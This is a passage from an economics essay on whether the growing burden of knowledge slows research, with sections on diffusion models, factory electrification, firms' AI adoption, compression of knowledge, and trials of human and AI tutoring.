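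Lost years may reduce innovation by more than this if people are most inventive when they are young. Benjamin Jones estimates from the careers of great innovators that lifetime potential fell by 30% over the century, or 0.36% a year. He describes this as nearly half of the decline in individual research productivity, comparing the 30% with a 68% fall in the absolute gain per worker. But the effects of shorter careers and other causes multiply. If shorter careers leave 70% of the original output and the total is 32%, other causes must have reduced output to 46% of what it would otherwise have been. In logs, shorter careers explain about 31% of the fall in absolute gains and 7% of the fall in percentage growth per researcher.

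Even this may overstate how much of the slowdown is due to learning. Most statistics on researchers count only people who already work in research. Someone who is still a student at 30 isn't counted, so a later start reduces the number of researchers more than it reduces what each one produces in a year.

Narrower expertise does lower what a working researcher produces, and it could matter much more. In the earlier example of Benjamin Jones's model, a researcher with 1% less breadth has 0.6% fewer ideas. In the patent data, inventors change field about 6% less often each decade. If that example holds and breadth falls at the same rate as field changes, ideas per person would fall by 0.37% a year.

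A far higher figure comes from *As Science Evolves*, also by Benjamin Jones. The number of scientific articles grows by about 5.5% a year. If a scientist can read only a fixed number of them, the share of existing knowledge that one person knows falls by 5.5% a year. Multiplying that by the same 0.6, ideas per person would fall by 3.3% a year.

| Assumption | Loss of ideas per researcher (% a year) | Share of the fall in percentage growth per researcher | Share of the fall in absolute gain per researcher |
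|---|---|---|---|
| Careers start 0.66 years later each decade | 0.20 | 4% | 18% |
| Lifetime potential falls by 30% a century | 0.36 | 7% | 31% |
| Breadth falls by 6% a decade | 0.37 | 7% | 32% |
| Breadth falls by 5.5% a year | 3.3 | 65% | more than all of it |

The middle two rows describe different effects, so they can be added. Together, shorter careers and narrower expertise explain about a seventh of the fall in percentage growth per researcher, but nearly two thirds of the fall in the absolute gain. Whether learning is a minor cause or the main one therefore depends heavily on which measure is used.

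For learning to explain most of the 5.1%, expertise would have to narrow nearly as fast as the last row assumes. That is unlikely, since many articles repeat or correct earlier ones and no researcher needs them all. The similarity between 5.5% and 5.1% is not evidence that one causes the other. The number of articles grows largely because the number of researchers does, and growth in the number of researchers also lowers research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it.

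### Fishing out

Fishing out could account for the whole of the 5.1%, but nobody can count the discoveries that remain, so researchers look for indirect signs.

Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, mapped the links between scientific concepts in 34 million papers. They looked for papers that connected two concepts and so completed a ring of linked concepts around an unexplored gap. In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a mathematical problem about routes through a network. His paper directly linked two subjects that earlier work had connected only through a chain of other topics. Just over two years later, other researchers filled the gap.

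Such papers are rare, at 0.84% of the total, and they tend to have more influence in the long run. Their share rose until about 1930 and then fell steadily until 2020. The share also fell when Kedrick and colleagues shuffled the concepts among papers at random, so the decline need not be due to fishing out. As a field matures, more of its concepts are already linked, so the chance of completing a new ring falls whatever scientists do. Kedrick and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the decline.

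### An ageing workforce

Older scientists might be less inventive even if they have nothing extra to learn. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, studied 3 million scientists who published between 1900 and 2020. They call a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with age.

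The decline was smaller for generalists. Lin and colleagues measured how quickly each scientist entered new fields as they published more papers. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, had an exponent of 0.72, so a tenfold increase in his papers corresponds to about five times as many fields. For a specialist physicist with an exponent of 0.23, the same increase corresponds to 1.7 times as many. Late in their careers, generalists were about as likely to write disruptive papers as specialists were at the start of theirs, though generalists published fewer papers overall. Generalists have become rarer in all ten disciplines the study compared.

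This suggests that narrower expertise makes scientists less original, as the burden of knowledge predicts. But papers that drew on more fields were less likely to be disruptive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing more subjects helps by giving scientists more ideas to combine. Lin and colleagues think generalists do better because they keep replacing the ideas they learned in training. Scientists also choose their own careers, and unusually original people may be more willing to change subject.

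The age of scientists may also reflect who gets grants. The blog Nintil reports that the average age at which American medical researchers won their first major federal grant rose from 35.7 in 1980 to 43 in 2016. That is two years per decade, three times as fast as the rise in age at first patent. The amount to learn is unlikely to have grown so much faster in medicine than in technology, so the difference probably reflects how the government awards grants. *age and the impact of innovations* notes that the age at first grant was still rising in 2020.

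The delay may slow innovation if researchers do their best work early. The Scientist's *Younger Scientists Are More Innovative, Study Finds* describes an analysis of millions of papers in which biomedical scientists were most creative early in their careers. If so, the funding system gives researchers independence after some of their best years.

### Institutional decay

Some critics of the burden of knowledge explanation blame worsening scientific institutions instead. They argue that reviewers favour people they know, funders prefer safe projects that need a lot of labour, and universities add hurdles as more people apply for a limited number of posts. These changes would also lead researchers to be older, work in larger teams and stay in one subject, which is the same evidence used to support the burden of knowledge. The cause matters for policy because a country can reform its universities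 more easily than it can reduce the amount there is to learn.

Decay is a plausible explanation for the rising age at first grant, but a less convincing one for the rest of the evidence. Inventors who don't need academic grants also start later, and their age at first patent rises at about the same rate as the age at which Nobel laureates do their great work. Decay would also have to explain why teams of mathematicians suddenly grew faster in the subfields where Soviet work was strongest, and why physicists became younger in the 1920s and then older again. Decay and the burden of knowledge could both contribute, in proportions that vary by field.

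### What would tell the explanations apart

A change that makes old knowledge easier to learn without adding new discoveries, such as a translation or a better textbook, could help distinguish learning from fishing out as the cause of the slowdown. If learning is slowing innovation, beginners in that subject should start research earlier and produce more. If the easy discoveries have already been made, they should start earlier but find little more than before. The release of Soviet mathematics cannot provide this test, because it also supplied new ideas.

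To separate learning from ageing, researchers could compare people of the same age in different decades. If a 45-year-old scientist now produces as much as a 45-year-old did in 1960, the slowdown comes from the workforce's mix of ages. If output has fallen at every age, an older workforce cannot be the main reason. Researchers would also need to measure discoveries directly rather than count papers, since papers per person can rise while discoveries become less important.

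Institutions differ between countries and between universities and companies, while the knowledge frontier in a subject is much the same everywhere. If institutional decay is the cause, beginners should be starting later mainly where grants and academic posts control entry. A funding agency could also award some grants at random among equally qualified young researchers and follow both recipients and non-recipients for a couple of decades. If those who became independent early did better work than those who had to wait, the wait was not necessary training.

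## Learning to use new technology

The burden of knowledge slows the people who make discoveries. But a discovery has little effect until other people learn to use it, so learning could slow changes in everyday technology even if invention were very fast.

### A model of catching up

The economists Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, modelled this delay with two levels of technology. *T* is the level people would use if every new method spread instantly, and *A* is the level they actually use. *T* grows at a constant rate *g*, and practice catches up at a speed of:

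dA/dt = Φ · (T − A)

Φ (capital phi, unrelated to the exponent φ in the idea production function) is the rate at which people close the gap. Nelson and Phelps assume it rises with education. If Φ is 0.1, practice improves each year by about a tenth of the gap, while *T* continues to advance.

The size of the gap in the long run follows in three steps:

1. Divide both sides by *A*. The growth rate of practice is Φ · (T − A)/A.
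2. If practice grows more slowly than *T*, the gap widens, which speeds practice up. If practice grows faster, the gap narrows, which slows it down. Practice therefore settles at the growth rate of *T*, which is *g*.
3. So g = Φ · (T − A)/A, which gives **(T − A)/A = g/Φ**.

With Φ = 0.1 and *g* = 2%, the best available technology is 20% ahead of the technology in use. Technology improving at 2% a year takes about nine years to gain 20%, so people are using what was the best technology about nine years ago.

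| Growth of the best technology | Φ | Lead over practice | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 20% | 9.1 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 10% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 100% | 6.9 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 50% | 4.1 |

In this model, faster invention leaves people further behind in percentage terms but fewer years behind, because they catch up faster when there is more to gain.

Suppose better education doubles Φ from 0.1 to 0.2 while *g* stays at 2%. The growth of practice jumps from 2% to 4% and then falls back to 2%, with half of the catching up done in about three years. Practice ends up 9% higher than it would otherwise have been. If *g* is 10%, the same change raises practice by 33%, so education is worth more when technology changes quickly. In this model, slow learning keeps everyday technology permanently out of date, but it doesn't lower the long-run growth rate.

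Nelson and Phelps cited evidence that better-educated American farmers adopted profitable new methods earlier. They thought these farmers could judge from farm journals and government advice which methods would work, while others sensibly waited to see their neighbours succeed. They admitted that some of the correlation may exist because prosperous, forward-looking families both educated their children and farmed in new ways. They also pointed out that a large company can assign scientists to follow new techniques, although the managers who decide whether to adopt the techniques still need to understand them.

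### When slow learning lowers growth

Nelson and Phelps assume that *T* grows at the same rate whatever people do with it. This assumption is wrong if invention depends on use, for example because engineers improve a machine after watching people work with it. One of the three growth models in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (Lucas, 1988) relies on skills that people learn on the job.

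Suppose we change Nelson and Phelps's model slightly so that new ideas come from people using current technology. Then dT/dt = θA, where θ (theta) is how fast technology would grow if everyone learned instantly, and the growth rate becomes g = θΦ/(Φ + g). With Φ = 0.1 and θ = 2.4%, technology grows at 2%, so slow learning reduces growth by a sixth. With θ = 24%, technology grows at about 11%, a reduction of more than half. Learning therefore matters most when invention could be very fast. Slow learning still doesn't set a maximum growth rate, because growth keeps rising with θ, though much more slowly.

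In Nelson and Phelps's model, the technology people use catches up with the best available technology, *T*, at a rate proportional to the gap between them, however large the gap is. Learning would limit the pace of everyday technology if people could not absorb new methods faster than some fixed rate. For example, if they could improve their practice by at most 5% a year while *T* grew at 10%, the gap would keep widening and everyday technology would advance at 5% a year.

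Skills that go out of date could limit the pace of technological change, because workers must keep replacing them. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), David Deming and Kadeem Noray used online job advertisements to measure how the skills employers wanted changed between 2007 and 2019. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering started with a large earnings advantage that shrank quickly, and they tended to leave the fastest-changing occupations as they gained experience. This suggests that keeping skills current is hard, although promotion into management may explain some of the moves.

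The time a worker needs to keep up with an occupation depends on how long it takes to learn and how fast it changes. If it takes four years to learn and 10% of its skills go out of date each year, a worker needs to spend 40% of their time studying to stay current. If 2% go out of date each year, studying takes 8% of their time, or about a month a year. At 25%, it would take all of their time.

An economy can adapt to new technology more easily than a single worker can, because young people can learn the current methods without first learning the old ones. But if people trained only at the start of a 40-year career, the average worker's training would be 20 years old. Relying on new generations to bring in new skills therefore keeps the workforce up to date only if technology changes slowly.

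### How long countries take

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long countries took to start using technologies after their invention. They covered 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 45 years.

Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country started using a technology from how its use grew there. In their model, use rises steeply when a technology is new to a country and then flattens, so a steeper curve means a more recent start. For steam and motor ships, their 2008 draft estimates that use began in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method often fails, though. Nearly a third of the draft's 1,278 estimates put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded them.

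Adoption lags became shorter over time. Half of the countries in the sample took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Part of this fall occurs because the data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1973 cannot show a lag of more than 30 years, and countries that had not adopted it by 2003 are left out of the calculation. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend among technologies invented before 1950, for which this problem is smaller.

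Countries therefore adopted new technology faster even as the amount to learn grew, so a fixed human capacity to learn cannot have set a fixed delay. Rising levels of schooling may have helped, but Comin and Hobijn did not study what caused the lags. In their model, the cost of adoption could include training, import restrictions or anything else that makes a new method expensive to introduce.

A country's lag in adopting new technology can shrink quickly. Japan was far behind other industrial countries in adopting steamships, but after the Meiji restoration, which began its rapid industrialisation, it adopted later nineteenth-century inventions about as fast as they did and twentieth-century inventions faster. Japanese brains cannot have changed much in a few decades, but schools, trade and government did.

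### Electric motors in old factories

Factory electrification is the best-documented case of people slowly changing how they used an invention. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian David (1990) compared it with computers, which had spread through American business in the 1970s and 1980s without the productivity gains economists expected.

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected them to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows beside them. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how electricity changed this arrangement:

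1. From about 1883, some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts.
2. In the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft.
3. Later, factories put a separate motor on each machine and removed the shafts.

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machines in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. The energy savings were minor, because power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could place the machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move materials through the space the drive shafts had occupied. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% or 30% with the same machines, workers and floor space.

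Productivity growth across manufacturing came much later. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that for about three decades output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it, and then more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929.

Learning explains some of this delay. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding complained that manufacturers did not yet see electricity as a way to distribute power inside a factory. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against separate motors except for the largest machines. But Crocker's reports were available almost two decades before productivity surged, so the main ideas were not new to engineers by then.

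David and Wright attribute the slow switch to electric power mainly to old factories that still worked. Suppose a product costs $80 to make in an existing plant, counting only running costs, and $90 in a new electric plant, counting $60 in running costs and $30 for the building and machines. Even an owner who understands electricity perfectly will keep the old plant. When it wears out, rebuilding it would also add $30 per product, bringing the cost to $110, so the owner will switch to the electric plant. One shoe factory in Maine still drove its machines from line shafts in 1962, though its owners surely knew about electric motors.

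Owners of new factories had no old plant to protect, so their choices provide a rough test of whether slow learning delayed the use of electric motors. Devine describes several factories from the 1890s that owners designed around groups of machines with their own motors. These owners applied the idea decades before it became common, which suggests that the rest were not simply slow to understand it. Buyers could also rely on the seller's knowledge. In 1893 a General Electric salesman proposed 17 motors for a textile mill in South Carolina, and the owners accepted his bid although it was the most expensive.

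Cost and regulation mattered too. A factory with a motor on every machine often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as one that drove the same machines in groups, because each motor had to be large enough for its machine's peak demand. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914, partly because regional power companies had largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could build larger networks. Wages rose sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended, and the investment boom of the 1920s made it easier to build new plants.

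All of these delays would lower Nelson and Phelps's Φ, so a low Φ shows that practice catches up slowly with technology, but not that people are slow to learn.

### How firms are taking up AI

The same problem affects figures on artificial intelligence. The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a large sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and then the question changed to cover "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old wording, about 9% of firms reported using AI in mid-2025. Figures from before and after the change are not comparable, because a firm that used AI only for its accounts or marketing could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

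Under the new wording, use has risen steadily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows use rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. Firms as a group therefore adopted AI at least as fast as they had expected.

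Other surveys give very different totals because they count differently:

| Survey | Whom it covers | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census, November 2025 to January 2026 | All US firms | 18% |
| The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | All US firms | 32% |
| Census, October 2026 release | US firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% |
| Survey of executives, 2026 | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
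| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Small firms that took part in its training programme | 86% |

The two early Census figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and the one for large firms is a recent average that the programmer Simon Willison charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The Goldman Sachs figure comes from The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) and covers a group that is not typical of small firms.

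Whether a firm uses AI is a weak measure of how much it has changed. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed the executives in the table's fourth row. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Among the Goldman Sachs firms, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their main operations. Many firms may have adopted AI without reorganizing their work around it, like the factory owner who bought an electric motor but kept the shafts.

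It is unclear how much of this delay comes from learning, leaving aside any bottleneck inside AI-assisted work itself. Old equipment is probably a smaller obstacle than it was for electrification, since many AI tools run on computers that firms already own. Regulation does not appear to stop firms from starting to use AI. Health care is heavily regulated, yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October, more than the average for all firms, according to Kent Applied.

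We would expect the higher rate among large firms if the effort of learning a tool did not grow with the number of people using it, because a few employees can work out how to use it and teach hundreds of others. But a large firm also has more departments, and it can answer yes if only one of them uses the technology. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 77% of owners said that more training and resources would help. That answer combines a need to learn with a need for money, so it does not isolate the role of learning either.

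## How old knowledge becomes quicker to learn

The training a science or technology requires depends on how its knowledge is organized as well as on how much of it there is. Knowledge can accumulate for centuries while the time a beginner needs to reach the frontier grows much less, or even shrinks. This can happen when a new theory makes old knowledge unnecessary, when a shorter theory, notation or method replaces a longer one (called compression), or when teachers get better at teaching the same material.

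### Replacement: what astronomers no longer learn

Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but every couple of years it moves backwards for about ten weeks. In the second century AD, Ptolemy reproduced this with the Earth at the centre of the universe. In his model, each planet moved around a small circle whose centre moved around a larger one. An astronomer had to learn the sizes and speeds of these circles separately for each of the five known planets, and the theory did not explain why they had those values.

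Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543. On his account, Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, just as a slower car seems to move backwards when you pass it. The Earth goes round the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so the Earth gains 0.46 degrees on Mars each day and a full circle in 780 days. Anyone who knows the two periods can therefore work out how often Mars appears to reverse. The same calculation for Jupiter, which takes 4,333 days to go round the Sun, gives 399 days. Ptolemy had a separate model for each of the five planets, and one of the two main circles in each was really the Earth's orbit, so his followers had been learning that orbit five times.

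Most of the saving in learning time came after Copernicus. He still assumed that planets move in circles, so he needed small extra circles of his own, and his predictions were no more accurate overall than Ptolemy's. Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses in 1609, and ten years later found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. The Martian year is 1.88 Earth years. Its square is 3.54, and the cube root of that is 1.52, so Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. A student who knows this rule and a planet's period does not have to learn its distance. Today's students can also skip the work of refining Ptolemy's circles, which took astronomers some 1,400 years.

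Few replacements are this complete. Relativity corrected Newton's mechanics, but physics students still learn Newton first, because his laws are simpler and accurate enough for most purposes. They then have to learn relativity as well. Quantum mechanics let Heisenberg's generation do great work with little classical physics, but students now also have to learn a century of additions to quantum mechanics.

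### Compression: numerals and algebra

Writing a million takes a million strokes in tally marks but seven digits in positional numerals, where a digit's value depends on its place. Roman numerals fall in between. Writing 1888 takes thirteen letters (MDCCCLXXXVIII), and larger numbers eventually need new letters.

Positional numerals also reduce what a pupil has to memorise. Someone who knows the 36 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, counting 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 as one, can multiply numbers of any length. In the Babylonian base-60 system the equivalent table would have 1,711 products, and scribes looked many of them up on clay tablets. Mesoudi notes that base 60 and Roman numerals both appear harder to learn than the system that replaced them. But better ideas aren't always easier, and he points out that Darwin's theory of evolution seems harder to learn than the mistaken idea that species change in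 order to reach a goal.

In algebra, a better notation can merge several rules into one. In the ninth century al-Khwarizmi, a scholar in Baghdad, wrote his equations in words. To solve "a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine" (x² + 10x = 39), he halved the 10 to get 5, squared it to get 25, added 39 to get 64, took the square root to get 8, and subtracted 5 to get 3. He did not allow negative numbers, so he needed one rule for this kind of problem, another for a square and a number equal to roots, and a third for roots and a number equal to a square. A pupil today writes all three as ax² + bx + c = 0 and learns one formula.

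*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) treats place notation as the model for all human mathematics. Mathematicians define a term, use it to define another, and so on, just as ten tens make a hundred and ten hundreds make a thousand. If each term stands for ten items from the layer below, a term ten layers up stands for ten billion of the original items.

Not everything can be shortened like this. If the order matters in a string of a hundred letters, each *a* or *b*, there are about 10³⁰ possible strings, and most have no pattern that would allow a shorter description. If only the number of *a*s matters, there are 101 possibilities, and three digits can specify any of them. Formal proofs seem to resemble the first case, since the order of their symbols matters. *Compression is all you need* (2026) argues that the mathematics people actually produce is more like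 the second, and tests this on MathLib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems in a form that computers can check. This may be partly because mathematicians choose problems whose proofs they can hope to follow, which makes the mathematics they know more compressible than mathematics as a whole.

The length of a statement is a poor measure of how long it takes to learn. Studies of reading give more direct evidence. Philip Seymour, Mikko Aro and Jane Erskine (2003) compared children learning to read in 13 European languages. At the end of the first school year, Finnish children, whose spelling follows pronunciation almost exactly, read 98% of common words correctly. Scottish children learning to read English read 34% correctly, and 76% a year later. The Scots start school about two years younger, which accounts for some of the gap, but Seymour and his colleagues concluded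 that irregular spelling more than doubles the time beginners need.

Someone also has to do the work of compressing knowledge. A proof that uses the same step five times can state it once and refer back to it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates how much of the possible saving proof writers achieved. The figure is 73% in MathLib, which volunteers keep revising, and 61% in other research proofs by people. It is lowest in a set of AI-written proofs about packing spheres. The measure counts only repetition, so it misses steps that writers separate out for clarity. Still, discoveries seem to arrive longer than they need to be. If results come in faster than people simplify them, a field could become harder to learn even though a short version of it exists.

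### The mathematics chart

Mesoudi plotted the date when people discovered each part of mathematics against the age at which British students now learn it. The table below shows four of his topics, with approximate dates. The last column is a rough calculation from the midpoint of each age range.

| Topic | Discovered | Age when learned | Years of history covered per year of study since the previous topic |
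|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and arithmetic | 2000 BC | 5–7 | |
| Algebra | AD 820 | 11–14 | 430 |
| Calculus and mechanics | 1680s | 16–18 | 190 |
| Measure theory | 1900 | 22 | 43 |

A logarithmic curve fits Mesoudi's points very closely (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). According to him, students who finish a British master's degree have learned no mathematics discovered after about 1900.

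He reads the chart as evidence of a growing burden. A year of study covers less and less history, and after 17 years a student is still more than a century behind. But the same chart shows a person of ordinary ability learning 3,900 years of work in those 17 years, including ideas that the best mathematicians of their time struggled to find.

We can't tell from the chart which reading is better, because it covers one country at one time. It would be more useful to compare the ages at which people learned the same topic in different centuries. For arithmetic, that age has fallen a lot. Samuel Pepys, who had a Cambridge degree and a senior post in English naval administration, began learning his multiplication table in 1662, at the age of 29. English schools now test it at eight or nine. Pepys is only one man, and much of the change comes from teaching arithmetic to everyone, but it shows that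 a topic's place on the chart can change.

The cut-off at 1900 also depends on which topics Mesoudi plotted. At about 17, British pupils who take optional decision mathematics learn a method Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959 for finding the shortest route through a network. It needs little more than addition, so they can learn it without working through the previous three centuries of mathematics. Discoveries often depend on earlier ones, but a student may need to know only a small part of what came before to start on a new topic.

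### Proportion or logarithm

Price found that the number of papers in a typical field of science doubles every 10 to 15 years. Suppose knowledge doubles every 15 years, which is a generous estimate because many papers add little. The effect on training then depends on how learning time rises with knowledge.

If learning time rises in proportion to knowledge, twice as much knowledge takes twice as long to learn. Mesoudi's model assumes this in the version where every step takes the same effort. If learning time rises with the logarithm of knowledge, each doubling of knowledge adds the same number of years. The table starts from 20 years of training and, for the logarithmic case, uses an assumed increase of one year per doubling.

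| Years from now | Knowledge (now = 1) | Training if proportional | Training if logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 15 | 2 | 40 years | 21 years |
| 30 | 4 | 80 years | 22 years |
| 60 | 16 | 320 years | 24 years |
| 150 | 1,024 | 20,480 years | 30 years |

In the proportional case, within a generation nobody would be able to learn a whole field, and the share that researchers learned would have to halve every 15 years to keep training the same length. In the logarithmic case, training would lengthen so slowly that people might hardly notice. It would still take up a whole career after about 500 years, but by then there would be 17 billion times as much to know.

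Inventors' age at first patent rose by almost exactly one year every 15 years, a pattern that resembles the logarithmic column. But inventors also specialised, so the data don't show that a whole field took only slightly longer to learn than it had 15 years before.

The mathematics chart cannot show whether learning time rises with the logarithm of knowledge, because its curve relates age to the date of discovery and not to the amount of knowledge. If knowledge had grown at a constant percentage rate since Babylon, the logarithmic rule would give a straight line, with each century of history adding the same number of years at school. The chart instead bends, with recent centuries adding more years each. This is at least partly because mathematics grew faster in recent centuries, but learning time may also rise faster than the logarithm.

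It is also hard to keep learning time growing only logarithmically with knowledge. For two units of knowledge to take 21 years to learn when one took 20, the time per unit must fall by 47%, and by about as much again every 15 years. Replacement and compression have occasionally achieved larger reductions, but the effects of teaching have been measured.

### How much faster teaching can get

Better teaching often means finding out what a learner is missing. *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984) describes an experiment by Bloom's student Leyton with second-year algebra and French classes. Teachers marked the questions on the first-year final exam that tested something students would need in the second year. Two classes then spent three or four hours of the first week relearning whichever of these points they had missed, while two others did a general review. After two weeks, the first two classes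 scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on a test of the new material.

Bloom's famous claim concerns one-to-one tutoring. Two other students of his, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, randomly assigned pupils aged about 9 to 14 either to a class of 30 or to a tutor who taught one to three pupils. The pupils had 11 lessons in probability or map-making over three weeks. The average tutored pupil finished two standard deviations above the average pupil in the class of 30, which is higher than 98% of pupils taught that way.

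According to Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, the experiments were sound but tutoring caused only part of the gain. Tutored pupils who did badly on a quiz got corrections and a second quiz, which took about an extra hour a week. A third group, taught in an ordinary class with the same corrections and retests, gained 1.1 standard deviations, so tutoring accounts for about 0.9. The final test also covered only the three weeks' material, which was new to everyone. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies found average gains of 0.84 standard deviations on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 on broad standardised ones. Only one of the 65 studies found a gain of two standard deviations.

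Later reviews found much smaller effects than Bloom did. Loeb and Robinson, in *Tutoring*, cite an average of about 0.29 across 96 randomised trials. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 trials and found an average of 0.42. In large American programmes judged by standardised tests, however, the gain was 0.21 with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 with 1,000 or more. Bigger programmes tend to give each tutor more pupils and each pupil fewer sessions.

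AI tutors could remove the shortage of tutors, and researchers have recently tested them in different settings. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), pupils in Sierra Leone worked in pairs with a chatbot that mostly answered with questions, in lessons their teachers had planned. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in remedial mathematics sessions in Tennessee. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some undergraduates use ordinary ChatGPT while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked lecturers to design AI aids for their own courses.

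| Trial | Learners | Length | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | 8 weeks | 0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils in 18 middle schools | 2 years | 0.06–0.08 per school year |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | 35 minutes | 0.28 at once, 0.21 a week later |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities | Full terms over three semesters | 0.26–0.32 |

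All four studies measured learning with tests that students took without AI. The estimates are imprecise, and the true gain in Sierra Leone could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product there, although an outside company wrote the tests. Stronger pupils gained more. Li and colleagues cannot tell which of the lecturers' 33 types of AI aid worked.

Two British trials are smaller or weaker. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi (2025), found that 165 secondary pupils did at least as well with an AI tutor as with human ones. But human tutors checked every message the AI wrote, and approved 76% of them with almost no changes. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 in school science from a platform called Medly, but only 644 of the 929 pupils who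 took the first test took the second, and dropout was higher among pupils who did not use Medly.

Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 earlier studies of AI and learning and found an effect size of 0.19, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. That is about what human tutors achieve in large programmes. The longest trial had the smallest effect, and Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains from AI were similar to those from Khan Academy exercises without it. When pupils made mistakes in an exercise session, they wrote to the tutor only 17% of the time. The tutor was always available, so the main limit was pupils' willingness to use it, which better software may not change much. How students use AI also matters, since those who had it write their essays lost their advantage within a week.

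These gains are measured in test scores, but the burden of knowledge is measured in time. Results from Contractor and Reyes allow a rough conversion. A single session raised the scores of students without AI by 1.02 standard deviations, and AI added 0.28, so students learned about a quarter more in the same time. If that held for a whole education, 20 years of training would shrink to 16. Growing knowledge would push it back to 20 in about five years in the proportional case above, and in about 75 years in the logarithmic case. No trial has come close to testing a whole education, and part of the gain in this trial had faded after a week. Even if the gain did hold, how long training stayed shorter would depend mostly on how well people compress what there is to learn.

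### What no theory shortens

Some knowledge cannot be shortened. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* gives the example of a long logical formula with no particular structure. Proving that no combination of true and false values satisfies it may amount to little more than checking the cases, and even a computer a billion times faster than a person would face the same problem.

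Outside mathematics, such facts are common. Evolution explains why there are so many beetles, but nobody can derive the name or diet of a particular species from it. A learner can't work out that the Finnish word for a dog is *koira*, so anyone who learns Finnish has to memorise thousands of words. Anatomy, law and much of medicine are partly like this. Fields that accumulate facts of this kind come closer to the proportional case than mathematics does, unless people look the facts up instead of learning them.

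Skill is a different limit, because understanding a method does not make a person fluent in it. In the totem-pole experiment, newcomers who had every recipe still spent a third of their session remaking what others had made. A child can learn the few dozen letters of an alphabet in weeks, but Dehaene notes that reading takes years of training and levels off at perhaps ten words a second. He thinks people could still improve writing systems and the way schools teach them. A trainee surgeon can understand an operation in an afternoon, yet general surgeons in the United States train for at least five years after medical school.

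## Tools that store knowledge and do part of the thinking

Shorter theories and better teaching cut the time it takes to learn something, whereas a tool may let people manage without learning it at all. A doctor who can look up drug doses, for example, does not have to memorise them all. A tool can store information, as a notebook does, or carry out the steps of a task, as a calculator does. It can also let people benefit from knowledge they never acquire, as when a biologist who knows little optics uses a microscope. Many tools do more than one of these jobs, and each job leaves the user with something different to learn.

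### Storing information

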